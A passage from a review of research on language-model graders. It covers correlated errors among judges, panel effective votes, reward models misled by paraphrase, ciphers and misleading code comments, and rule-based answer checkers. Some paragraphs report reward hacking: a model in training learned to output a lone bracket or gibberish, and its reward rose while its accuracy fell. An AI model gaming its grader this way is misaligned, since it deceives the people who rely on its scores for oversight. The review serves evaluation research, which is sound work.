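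Published benchmark scores can make $c$ look higher than it is. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84.0% if unfinished attempts were left out and 62.6% if they counted as failures. On a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training, it scored 54.7%.

In a small follow-up, graders decided which revisions to keep. On the factual questions, a grader with an AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. In mathematics, a grader with an AUC of 0.425 accepted half of the harmful revisions. Haiku's final mathematics score was 23.8% with this grader, compared with 35.0% when the program accepted revisions at random. Even the automatic check raised the score to only 36.3%. Each result comes from only two or three runs.

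The tasks differed in subject and difficulty, but the study did not present the same questions in different notations. Its results support a link between solving and grading, but extending that link to formats is an inference.

### Do graders really solve the problem again?

Some graders solve the problem themselves, at least when they write out their reasoning. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 open models and GPT-4o to solve problems and grade each other's solutions without reference answers. Graders often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one under review. They rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder. On the hard problems, 39.1% of these false rejections contained a mistake in the grader's own solution. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that graders rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of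 problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

Other results don't fit the model as well. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Two independent wrong answers to a mathematics problem should rarely match, so if the grader solves each problem independently, it is hard to explain why it accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make fewer obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves, and suggest that their wrong solutions are coherent enough to convince a grader. The two Qwen models share a developer, but nearly all the graders showed the same pattern.

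*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives an early example of the same weakness. GPT-4 could solve a problem when asked separately, but it misjudged other answers to the problem because they misled it. The paper proposed having the grader write its own answer first and use it as a reference. This makes the model's first assumption more realistic, but it cannot help with a problem that the grader gets wrong by itself.

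### How often models make the same mistakes

The shared error rate matters most when the grader is weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar rate, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random mistakes. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random mistakes. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

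The 60% figure can replace the guess about $r$ in the worked case. A grader with $c = 0.4$ is wrong 60% of the time. If 60% of those wrong answers match the other model's mistake, $r$ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the AUC is 0.52, barely above chance. The same calculation with $c = 0.9$ gives 0.92, almost unchanged from 0.93. This assumes the grader is as accurate on the questions the other model missed as on the rest. Models tend to find the same questions hard, which would raise $r$ further.

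Kim and colleagues also used several models as graders, treating each one's answers as the answer key, as in the solver model. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether actual verdicts show the same bias. They measured the similarity of two models by how much their answers agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

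$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

For example, two independent models that each get 70% of four-option questions right should agree on 52% of them, because both will be right on 49% and both will choose the same wrong option on 3%. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice.

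Nine graders then marked free-text answers from 39 models without reference answers. Models more similar to a grader tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had answered 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

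Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones had mistakes that were more alike. Goel and colleagues point out that their results are correlations, and that testing for a causal effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

### What a panel of graders adds

If graders made independent mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them. But Gupta and Joshi note that nine leading graders count as only about two independent votes. The source of that figure is Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people chose a label, and the most common choice was treated as correct.

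The number of effective votes depends on $n$, the size of the panel, and $\bar\rho$, the average correlation between the members' errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent graders of the same accuracy.

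Some of this may reflect disputed labels, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. When the graders reasoned step by step, the figure for the whole set fell to 1.94.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found even stronger dependence among newer models. Each grader saw two responses to a prompt and had to pick the better one. The table shows results for the same 400 pairs.

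| Panel | Graders | Effective votes | Average member's accuracy (%) | Majority's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.77 | 66 | 70.5 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 1.64 | 87 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 92 | 93.3 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 3.83 | 78 | 91.5 |

The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, although the models come from three companies. Between leading models and small open ones, the average correlation was only 0.07. Combining the two kinds raised the number of effective votes, which measures how much independent information a panel has, but a majority vote of the three strongest models was still the most accurate. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

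A panel's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its graders share. Three graders might each give an answer eight out of ten because it deserves an eight, or because it deserves a five and all three overrated it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general and concludes that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. The paper recommends checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate grader, over two closely related language models.

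Shared errors matter more when a developer uses the panel to select outputs, because picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favours those the whole panel overrates. Averaging the scores doesn't fix this, since it removes only the errors that differ between graders.

### Are format-specific errors shared too?

None of these studies rewrote the same items in an unfamiliar notation to see whether graders made the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues used both multiple-choice and free-text versions of their questions but measured similarity only on the multiple-choice ones. Kim and colleagues took their data from leaderboards and did not compare formats.

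The two panel studies varied how they asked for a verdict. Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the labels, and the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Hossain and colleagues had small open models either pick the better response directly or rate both and compare the ratings. On the main dataset, two graders' errors were no more correlated when they used the same method than when they used different ones. Changing how the verdict is requested is therefore unlikely to make a panel's graders much more independent of each other, but these results don't show what happens when the item being graded is in a rare notation.

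We can only infer how high $r$ is. Models learn from similar text, so they probably have similar gaps, but two models with the same gap won't always give the same wrong answer. When a task changes a familiar rule, any model can easily make the mistake of giving the usual answer. A grader that adds in base 10 when the sum is in base 9 will accept the answer of another model that did the same, so $r$ could be high on these tasks. A long Brainfuck program can fail in many ways, so two models that both fail are unlikely to produce the same wrong output. In that case $r$ could be low, and the grader would mostly reject correct programs, unless it accepts whatever looks plausible.

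### When checking is easier than solving

The solver model does not apply to every task, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes, however hard it was to solve. *Competence, Not Accuracy* acknowledges this and excludes tasks where a quick check, such as looking at the units, is enough.

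*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from checking answers across 37 models and nine sets of problems. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of problems right and 80% of the answers a grader accepts are right, the gain is 20 points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

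Gains were also smaller for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking the result. A shortcut does exist, which is to multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare, but the graders may not have used it. Graders gained least from checking their own answers, and they accepted more of another model's wrong answers the more its solutions resembled their own.

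In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked each step of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had got right. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the models did better than approving every step, which would have made the two shares equal.

Checking can also be harder than solving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of producing two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. This is easy, but checking whether two given networks differ in structure can be hard. When a question has only one right answer, though, anyone who can solve it can also check an answer by comparing it with their own.

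A quick check helps with an unfamiliar format only if the grader can carry it out in that format. A grader that confuses two digits in an unfamiliar script cannot reliably find repeats in a Sudoku written in that script. A grader that has to judge a Brainfuck program by reading it must follow every command, and there is often no quick check.

### When a reference answer is enough

A grader with a reference answer does not need to solve the problem. It only has to decide whether the submitted answer means the same thing as the reference, although it must still be able to read both. This works for benchmarks and for training on problems with known answers. It is much less useful for monitoring, where nobody has written down in advance what the monitored system should do.

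Some graders also overrule the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade by them. An ideal grader would accept an answer that matches the wrong reference. The table shows accuracy on a set of school science questions when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Grader | Original reference (%) | Replaced reference (%) |
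|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B with step-by-step reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

In most of the new errors, the grader rejected an answer that matched the replacement reference. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement was the answer the grader would have given itself, so the graders could follow the procedure but often relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

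Random replacements can be absurd, and a grader that rejects an absurd reference might be useful in practice. GPT-4o did better with plausible replacements, at 77.1%. But rejecting references that conflict with prior knowledge would be harmful when a task changes a familiar rule. For example, a correct reference for a base-9 sum conflicts with what models have learned about addition. GPT-5's results suggest that newer models may have largely overcome this problem, although Lee and colleagues tested false facts, not changed rules.

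References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging several graders does not help here, because they all mark down a correct answer that the reference leaves out.

### When a tool can do the work

A grader with an interpreter can run a program instead of working out what it does. Giving GPT-5.4 a workspace greatly improved its results in Brainfuck, and the same tools should help a grader, at least when the task specifies the correct output. The grader then needs to choose good tests and read the results, and the tests and results could both be in a familiar format.

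Choosing good tests is hard. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a sample of software tasks in which, for 28.5% of the tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. When language models wrote new tests to fix such weaknesses, 61.9% of the new tests were defective. A grader that writes its own tests still depends on its own competence, though it needs to understand the task more than it needs to be fluent in the rare language.

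Proof checkers such as the widely used Lean are stricter, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's most common answer earned a reward only if it passed a check in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when training used known answers. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. One system translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

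A more general remedy is to have the grader translate an item into a familiar notation before judging it, though this can also go wrong. None of these studies tested such a grader, but the solver model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The large models that Reddy and colleagues tested converted numbers from other scripts correctly 77% to 92% of the time. If a grader solves 90% of four-option questions after a correct conversion and none after a faulty one, its $c$ would be between 0.69 and 0.83. If its mistakes were evenly spread, its AUC would be between 0.80 and 0.89, compared with 0.60 for the grader that solved only 40% in the unfamiliar format. The benefit would be smaller if the grader and the model under review made the same conversion errors.

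Translation helps only if the grader detects that translation is needed and has enough tokens to do it. An interpreter shows only what a program does on the inputs tested, so a monitor looking for a harmful action that happens only in rare conditions may also need to read the code.

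## Graders faced with the same answer written differently

A direct way to look for format-dependent errors is to rewrite an answer without changing its meaning and grade it again. Researchers have done this with reward models, code graders and mathematics graders. Verdicts often change, though one study of mathematics grading suggests that writing style is not always the main problem.

### Reward models and rewritten pairs

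*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models on items from RewardBench, altered with 28 kinds of change. RewardBench is a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it prefers the better response. All ten models were near the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024.

Few changes to a response preserve its quality exactly. For example, putting quotation marks around a response doesn't change its meaning but makes it look odd, so a reward model could reasonably lower its score. Wu and colleagues therefore usually changed both responses in the same way and checked only whether the model still preferred the better one. The table shows three of the models' accuracy before and after some of these changes.

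| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (%) | InternLM2 20B (%) | Skywork-Critic 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer layouts swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Code minified | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 96 |
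| Right code labelled "bad", wrong code "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Prompt in a letter-shift cipher, shift of 13 | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
| Prompt in a letter-shift cipher, shift of 2 | 91 → 60 | 92 → 65 | 95 → 80 |

In every mathematics item in the benchmark, the right solution happens to put its final answer in a box, and the wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore score well just by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, right solutions lost reward and wrong ones gained it, which suggests that the models had learned this preference. The effect on scores ranged from no loss for InternLM2 to a fall from 95% to 73% for Skywork-Reward. A model that relied only on layout would have scored close to zero after the swap, so even Skywork-Reward relied mostly on something else.

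Minifying code means shortening its variable names and removing unnecessary spaces, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. On minified code, nine of the ten models lost at most 9 points of accuracy, and the other lost 18. Accuracy fell much further, to between 10% and 63%, when every line of the right program ended with the comment "bad" and every line of the wrong one with "good". This test is deliberately hostile, because the comments push the grader's judgements of the two programs in opposite directions. When both programs carried the comment "bad", only one model lost more than 7 points.

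A person would see no difference when look-alike letters replace ordinary ones, but a tokenizer receives different characters. The results for paraphrases are harder to interpret because a language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not strictly guarantee equal meaning. Some changes of preference may therefore have been justified.

The cipher test follows *Embers of Autoregression*, which found that GPT-4 decoded a common shift of 13 far better than a rare shift of 2. In this test, only the prompt was in cipher, and the two responses stayed in plain English. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 88% with the ordinary prompt, 66% with the common cipher and 62% with the rare one. Most of the loss came from using a cipher at all, and only about 4 points came from its rarity. That 4-point gap is uncertain, because the printed instructions for the rare cipher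 wrongly describe it as a shift of 13. The accuracies also don't show how much of the prompt the models could read, since a grader can sometimes pick the better response without knowing the question.

The changes also altered the models' ranking. Seven of the ten models score each response, while the other three name the better one. Among the seven that give scores, the model that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who chose it for its benchmark score might have done better with another model on less tidy input.

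### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording by training it to give a response and its paraphrase the same score. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ with a known score $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the training minimised

$$(R(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y}))^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. The first term penalises a wrong score, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the second term matters, and was 10 in the main experiments. For comparison, they trained another model that simply treated the paraphrases as extra examples.

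| Items | Training | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after changes (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 |
| Chat | Paraphrases as extra examples | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 |
| Chat | Equal scores | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Hard chat | Equal scores | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Code and mathematics | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 |
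| Code and mathematics | Equal scores | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

The drop on chat items shrank by 7.4 points, or roughly half, but 3.1 of those points came from lower accuracy on the original items and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the changed ones. On the hard chat items, slightly more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items. That loss of accuracy may matter less than it seems, because graders can also score well on the original items by using shortcuts such as preferring boxed answers.

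The training data contained only conversations, changed only by paraphrasing. The model still became steadier on code and mathematics, and under changes quite unlike paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. A language-model grader chose the equal-score model's pick over the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. That grader may itself be biased toward some formats, although the advantage remained when the two responses were almost equally long.

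A reward model's sensitivity to wording matters more when the reward model is training another model, because that model can learn to write whatever scores well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a model against a grader of reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

### Comments and variable names in code

Developers sometimes ask a language model whether a program is correct when they have no tests to run. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured how six graders were affected by six kinds of change that don't alter a program's behaviour. The programs were written by people for a beginners' programming contest, in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, the study used 200 problems, each with one correct program and one that ran but gave wrong output. The graders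 saw the task and one program, and reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

The table shows the share of Python programs that two of the graders accepted. An ideal grader would accept every correct program and no wrong ones.

| Change | GPT-4o, correct (%) | GPT-4o, wrong (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
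| The comment "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| A comment implying an expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| One function that is never used | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |
| A comment implying a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |

The comment "correct code" raised acceptance of both correct and wrong programs, and comments describing a different task lowered it. GPT-4o's largest drop was in Java, where misleading comments cut its acceptance of correct programs by 26.7 points. The "correct code" comment affected Llama-3.1-70B even more. Placed at the top, it raised the model's acceptance of correct Python programs from 49.0% to 83.3%, and of wrong ones from 16.5% to 41.9%.

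These changes affected how often the models accepted programs overall more than how well they distinguished correct programs from wrong ones. Without any change, GPT-4o accepted correct Python programs 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With either the "correct code" comment or the misleading comments, the gap was still 43 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the unchanged programs strictly, and its gap was slightly larger with the "correct code" comment (48 points) than without it (45 points).

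The flattering comment does more harm when only the wrong programs carry it. GPT-4o would then accept 84.7% of correct programs and 49.0% of wrong ones, and the gap would shrink to 36 points. This could happen if a model learned during training that such comments earn rewards.

Moon and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in Python programs with random strings. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the programs more strictly when the new names had one letter and more leniently when they had two or more, with leniency increasing up to 48 letters. The leniency is surprising, because the new names were meaningless. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across graders and languages, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of correct programs from 80% to 89% and of wrong programs from 37% to 53%. The most likely explanation is a general preference for longer text, which other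 studies have found in graders of ordinary prose.

Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to write test cases before judging. On wrong programs, the average shift caused by the six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but on correct programs it fell only from 5.2 to 4.2. Overall accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 66.8% because the grader rejected many more correct programs. Changing only the prompt is a weaker check than running the program.

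The average shift was nearly the same in all five languages, between 7.4 and 8.0 points. All five are widely used, so the study does not show what happens in a rare language. The graders date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

### Notes attached to an answer

A grader's verdict can also change when the code stays the same and only its description changes. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave graders two pieces of code, A and B, and asked which was better. They added one of 11 notes to the prompt, such as a note that A was "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and B an unrefined draft. The pairs came from a benchmark of 5,352 that covers writing programs, repairing them and writing tests for them.

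The order of the answers also mattered, so two small open models graded every pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy on program writing.

| Description of A | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, A right (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, B right (%) | Qwen3-4B, A right (%) | Qwen3-4B, B right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| A refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| Confident in tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
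| Long and highly detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 57.6 | 80.2 |

Describing A as refined or confident made both graders more likely to choose it, which raised their accuracy when A was correct and lowered it when B was. Describing A as long and detailed made them less likely to choose it, whereas graders in Moon and colleagues' study preferred longer text. This may be because the graders here only read a remark about length, and the code itself did not get longer.

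Averaging over the two orders would hide nearly all of this. Qwen3-4B's average stays between 69% and 72% in all four rows. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which the notes affected most, averages between 50% and 53%, so it could hardly tell the programs apart. Qwen3-4B was more easily swayed on harder items. On program repairs with the right answer in position A, the note about refinement raised its accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6% on hard items and from 94.4% to 97.6% on easy ones. Easy items leave little room for improvement, but the pattern is consistent with graders relying on a description when they cannot judge the code.

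Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but to save money they ran it only with the right answer in position A. The note about refinement raised its accuracy on program repair from 82.9% to 92.5%. A note that A had rich formatting and "engaging trivia" lowered its accuracy on test writing from 77.5% to 61.0%. Because they didn't test the model with the right answer in position B, we can't tell whether the rise reflects better judgement or a stronger preference for A.

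Some of these notes would be fair evidence if they were true. For example, a reader with limited time could reasonably expect a revised program to be better than a draft. But a grader can read the code, and when a note lowers accuracy from 44.3% to 8.4%, the grader is basing its verdict largely on the note instead of the code.

The general-purpose Qwen3-4B grader gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. Its accuracy was far above 44%, so the missing verdicts evidently were not counted as errors, and the published scores may cover only an easier subset of the pairs.

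### Answer checkers reject, model graders accept

In mathematics, developers can grade answers with fixed rules instead of a language model, which usually leads to different errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions to problems from four collections. GPT-4o labelled the solutions right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

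More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right. However, they rejected an average of 14% of right answers from the strongest model tested, and as many as 22% on the hardest collection. A checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90° in a geometry problem. False rejections became more common as the models being graded got stronger, which Huang and colleagues attribute to harder problems that only those models can solve. The checkers did much worse outside mathematics, accepting only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same study.

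Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, carried out the audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and when they read 200 of these answers, they found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, whereas a false rejection rate is a share of correct answers. The model under test had written four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, which suggests that the checker rejected roughly a tenth of the model's correct answers, or a little more. That is close to the 10.4% for the rule-based checker on MATH-500.

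False rejections do the most damage early in training, when correct answers are scarce. A model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt at it gets the same reward. The checker rejected all eight attempts at 50% of problems, while the language models that rechecked the answers rejected all eight at only 35%.

A model grader can recover some of the right answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Huang and colleagues had language models recheck only the rejected answers. One model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, recovered 59% of the wrongly rejected answers, but about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong. Because it checked only rejected answers, more than 98% of the answers the combined system accepted were still right, and the share of right answers that passed rose by about 3 points. Training Qwen2.5-7B with a similar combination, using a smaller grader, raised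 its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took about a quarter longer.

Model graders used alone are more likely to be too lenient, like the one that passed a third of wrong answers on MATH-500. Some of the answers they accept are clearly wrong. Huang and colleagues gave graders fake answers of 13 kinds, including lone symbols and gibberish. The table shows how often four graders accepted a lone symbol, such as an opening bracket, as an answer.

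| Grader | Size | Empty symbols accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B | 18.9 |

At both sizes, the version specialised for mathematics was easier to fool. The solver model of grading does not cover this case, because the graders had a reference answer but were weak at comparing other answers with it.

The low rate for Qwen2.5-72B may not hold for other fake answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a different study in which single symbols and stock opening phrases led the same model to accept 66.8% of fake answers on average. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

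A model in training can discover such weaknesses on its own. Huang and colleagues trained a small grader, which became more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But when they used it to train another model, that model learned after about 450 steps to output a single bracket or long stretches of nonsense. Its rewards rose sharply while its real accuracy fell. On this task, graders that gave a verdict directly, without written reasoning, were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of fake answer, and training with it produced no such collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

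Strict rules also shape what a model learns, though less harmfully. Gupta and Joshi report that one model started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English, and another learned to put a box around its answers. In their survey, whether a checker was too strict or too lenient depended on what it tested and who built it, so they warn against assuming that rules are always too strict and models always too lenient. For example, rules that test only part of a requirement can be too lenient, and software tests written by a language model mostly rejected good programs.

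### When a standard style does not help

If unfamiliar presentation causes grading errors, tidying up an answer should correct many of them. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RealMath-Eval*, whose benchmark has 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems. They converted the answers to text and had experts mark them. Four graders then marked the same answers, using a reference solution and a marking scheme that awards points for each step. For comparison, the researchers had language models of varying ability write 224 solutions to the same problems as if they were students.

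| Grader | Model-written solutions, mark off by 2 or more points (%) | Students' solutions, mark off by 2 or more points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4 | 48.7 |

All four graders did worse on students' solutions. Vague marking schemes are unlikely to be the reason, because when a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the marks matched the first person's exactly and none differed by two points or more.

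Mao and colleagues then took 72 answers to which Gemini 3 Pro had given very inaccurate marks and rewrote them in a standard style, keeping each student's reasoning. After the rewriting, 88.9% of the marks were still off by at least two points, and only 2.8% were exactly right. Even this small improvement may not be due to the rewriting. The researchers had chosen these answers because the marking errors were large, so some errors would probably have been smaller on a second marking anyway.

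The difficulty seems to lie partly in the reasoning itself. Mao and colleagues used a smaller language model to measure how predictable each step in a faulty passage was. They recorded the highest probability that the model gave, before seeing the step, to any token in it. This averaged 0.33 for errors by language models and 0.11 for errors by students. Rewriting the students' steps in a standard style lowered their average to 0.06. A student's reasoning can thus be unfamiliar to a model even in familiar notation, and changing the layout won't fix that.

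Many of the errors also concerned how strictly to mark. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of Gemini's serious errors by cause. In 41%, Gemini judged the severity of a mistake differently from the human marker, often by giving partial credit that the marking scheme did not allow. In 31%, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 28% involved non-standard presentation or skipped steps, though rewriting corrected few of these errors.

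This is good evidence against blaming surface format for every grading error, but all 72 answers the study rewrote were ones the grader had already marked badly. Some of the answers it had marked well might have received different marks in another style, just as the reward models' preferences changed with style.

### One judgement, two forms of verdict

A grader can also contradict itself when only the form of the verdict changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity at three out of five, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These verdicts conflict only if a three counts as similar.

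To find out where such differences arise, Feldhus and colleagues looked inside five open models: Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion), and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The models judged whether sentences were grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, which of two responses was better, and how positive a review was.

For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, one deserving a higher rating than the other. They summarised the model's output as an expected rating,

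$$\text{expected rating} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \, P(r),$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability the model gives to rating $r$. If it gives 0.6 to a three and 0.4 to a four, the expected rating is 3.4. They then estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference in expected rating between the two prompts. The estimate multiplies the change in the sending component's activity by how strongly the rating responds to the component that receives it.

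To check these estimates, they ran the model on one prompt of a pair and set only the most important connections to their state on the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, changing at most 200 connections this way recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Changing the same number of random connections recovered almost none of it. The method failed for Gemma-3-12B on comparing responses and rating reviews. It gave mixed results for Llama on rating reviews and on judging whether one sentence followed from another.

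Next, they traced the important connections twice on the same material, once when the model gave a rating and once when it chose a label such as yes or no. The connections that mattered in both cases form what they call the latent evaluator, a shared stage in the middle and later layers. The rest form separate output stages that turn the judgement into a number or a word. For example, they analysed 17 attention heads, which move information between tokens, when Gemma-3-12B judged grammar. Three mattered for both ratings and yes-or-no answers, nine only for ratings, and five only for yes-or-no answers. On this account, a model can reach the same internal judgement both times and still give inconsistent verdicts, because the two output stages convert it differently.

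The shared stage might be where the model reads the text, since it has to do that for either form of verdict. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues switched off the stage's components and compared the damage with that from switching off a random set of the same size. When the shared stage was large, judgement collapsed in both cases, so tests of factual knowledge are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared stage, but to about 20% without the random set. This suggests that the shared stage matters more for judging than for recalling facts.

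The other models fit this account less well. Gemma-3-12B's score on the same clinical questions fell from 79% to 18% without the shared stage, but only to about 56% without random components, so judging and factual recall seem to depend on the same parts of that model. Llama did about equally badly on a test of true and false statements whether it lost the shared stage or random components. Neither removal changed the knowledge scores of Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, by much, so the comparison is uninformative for that model.

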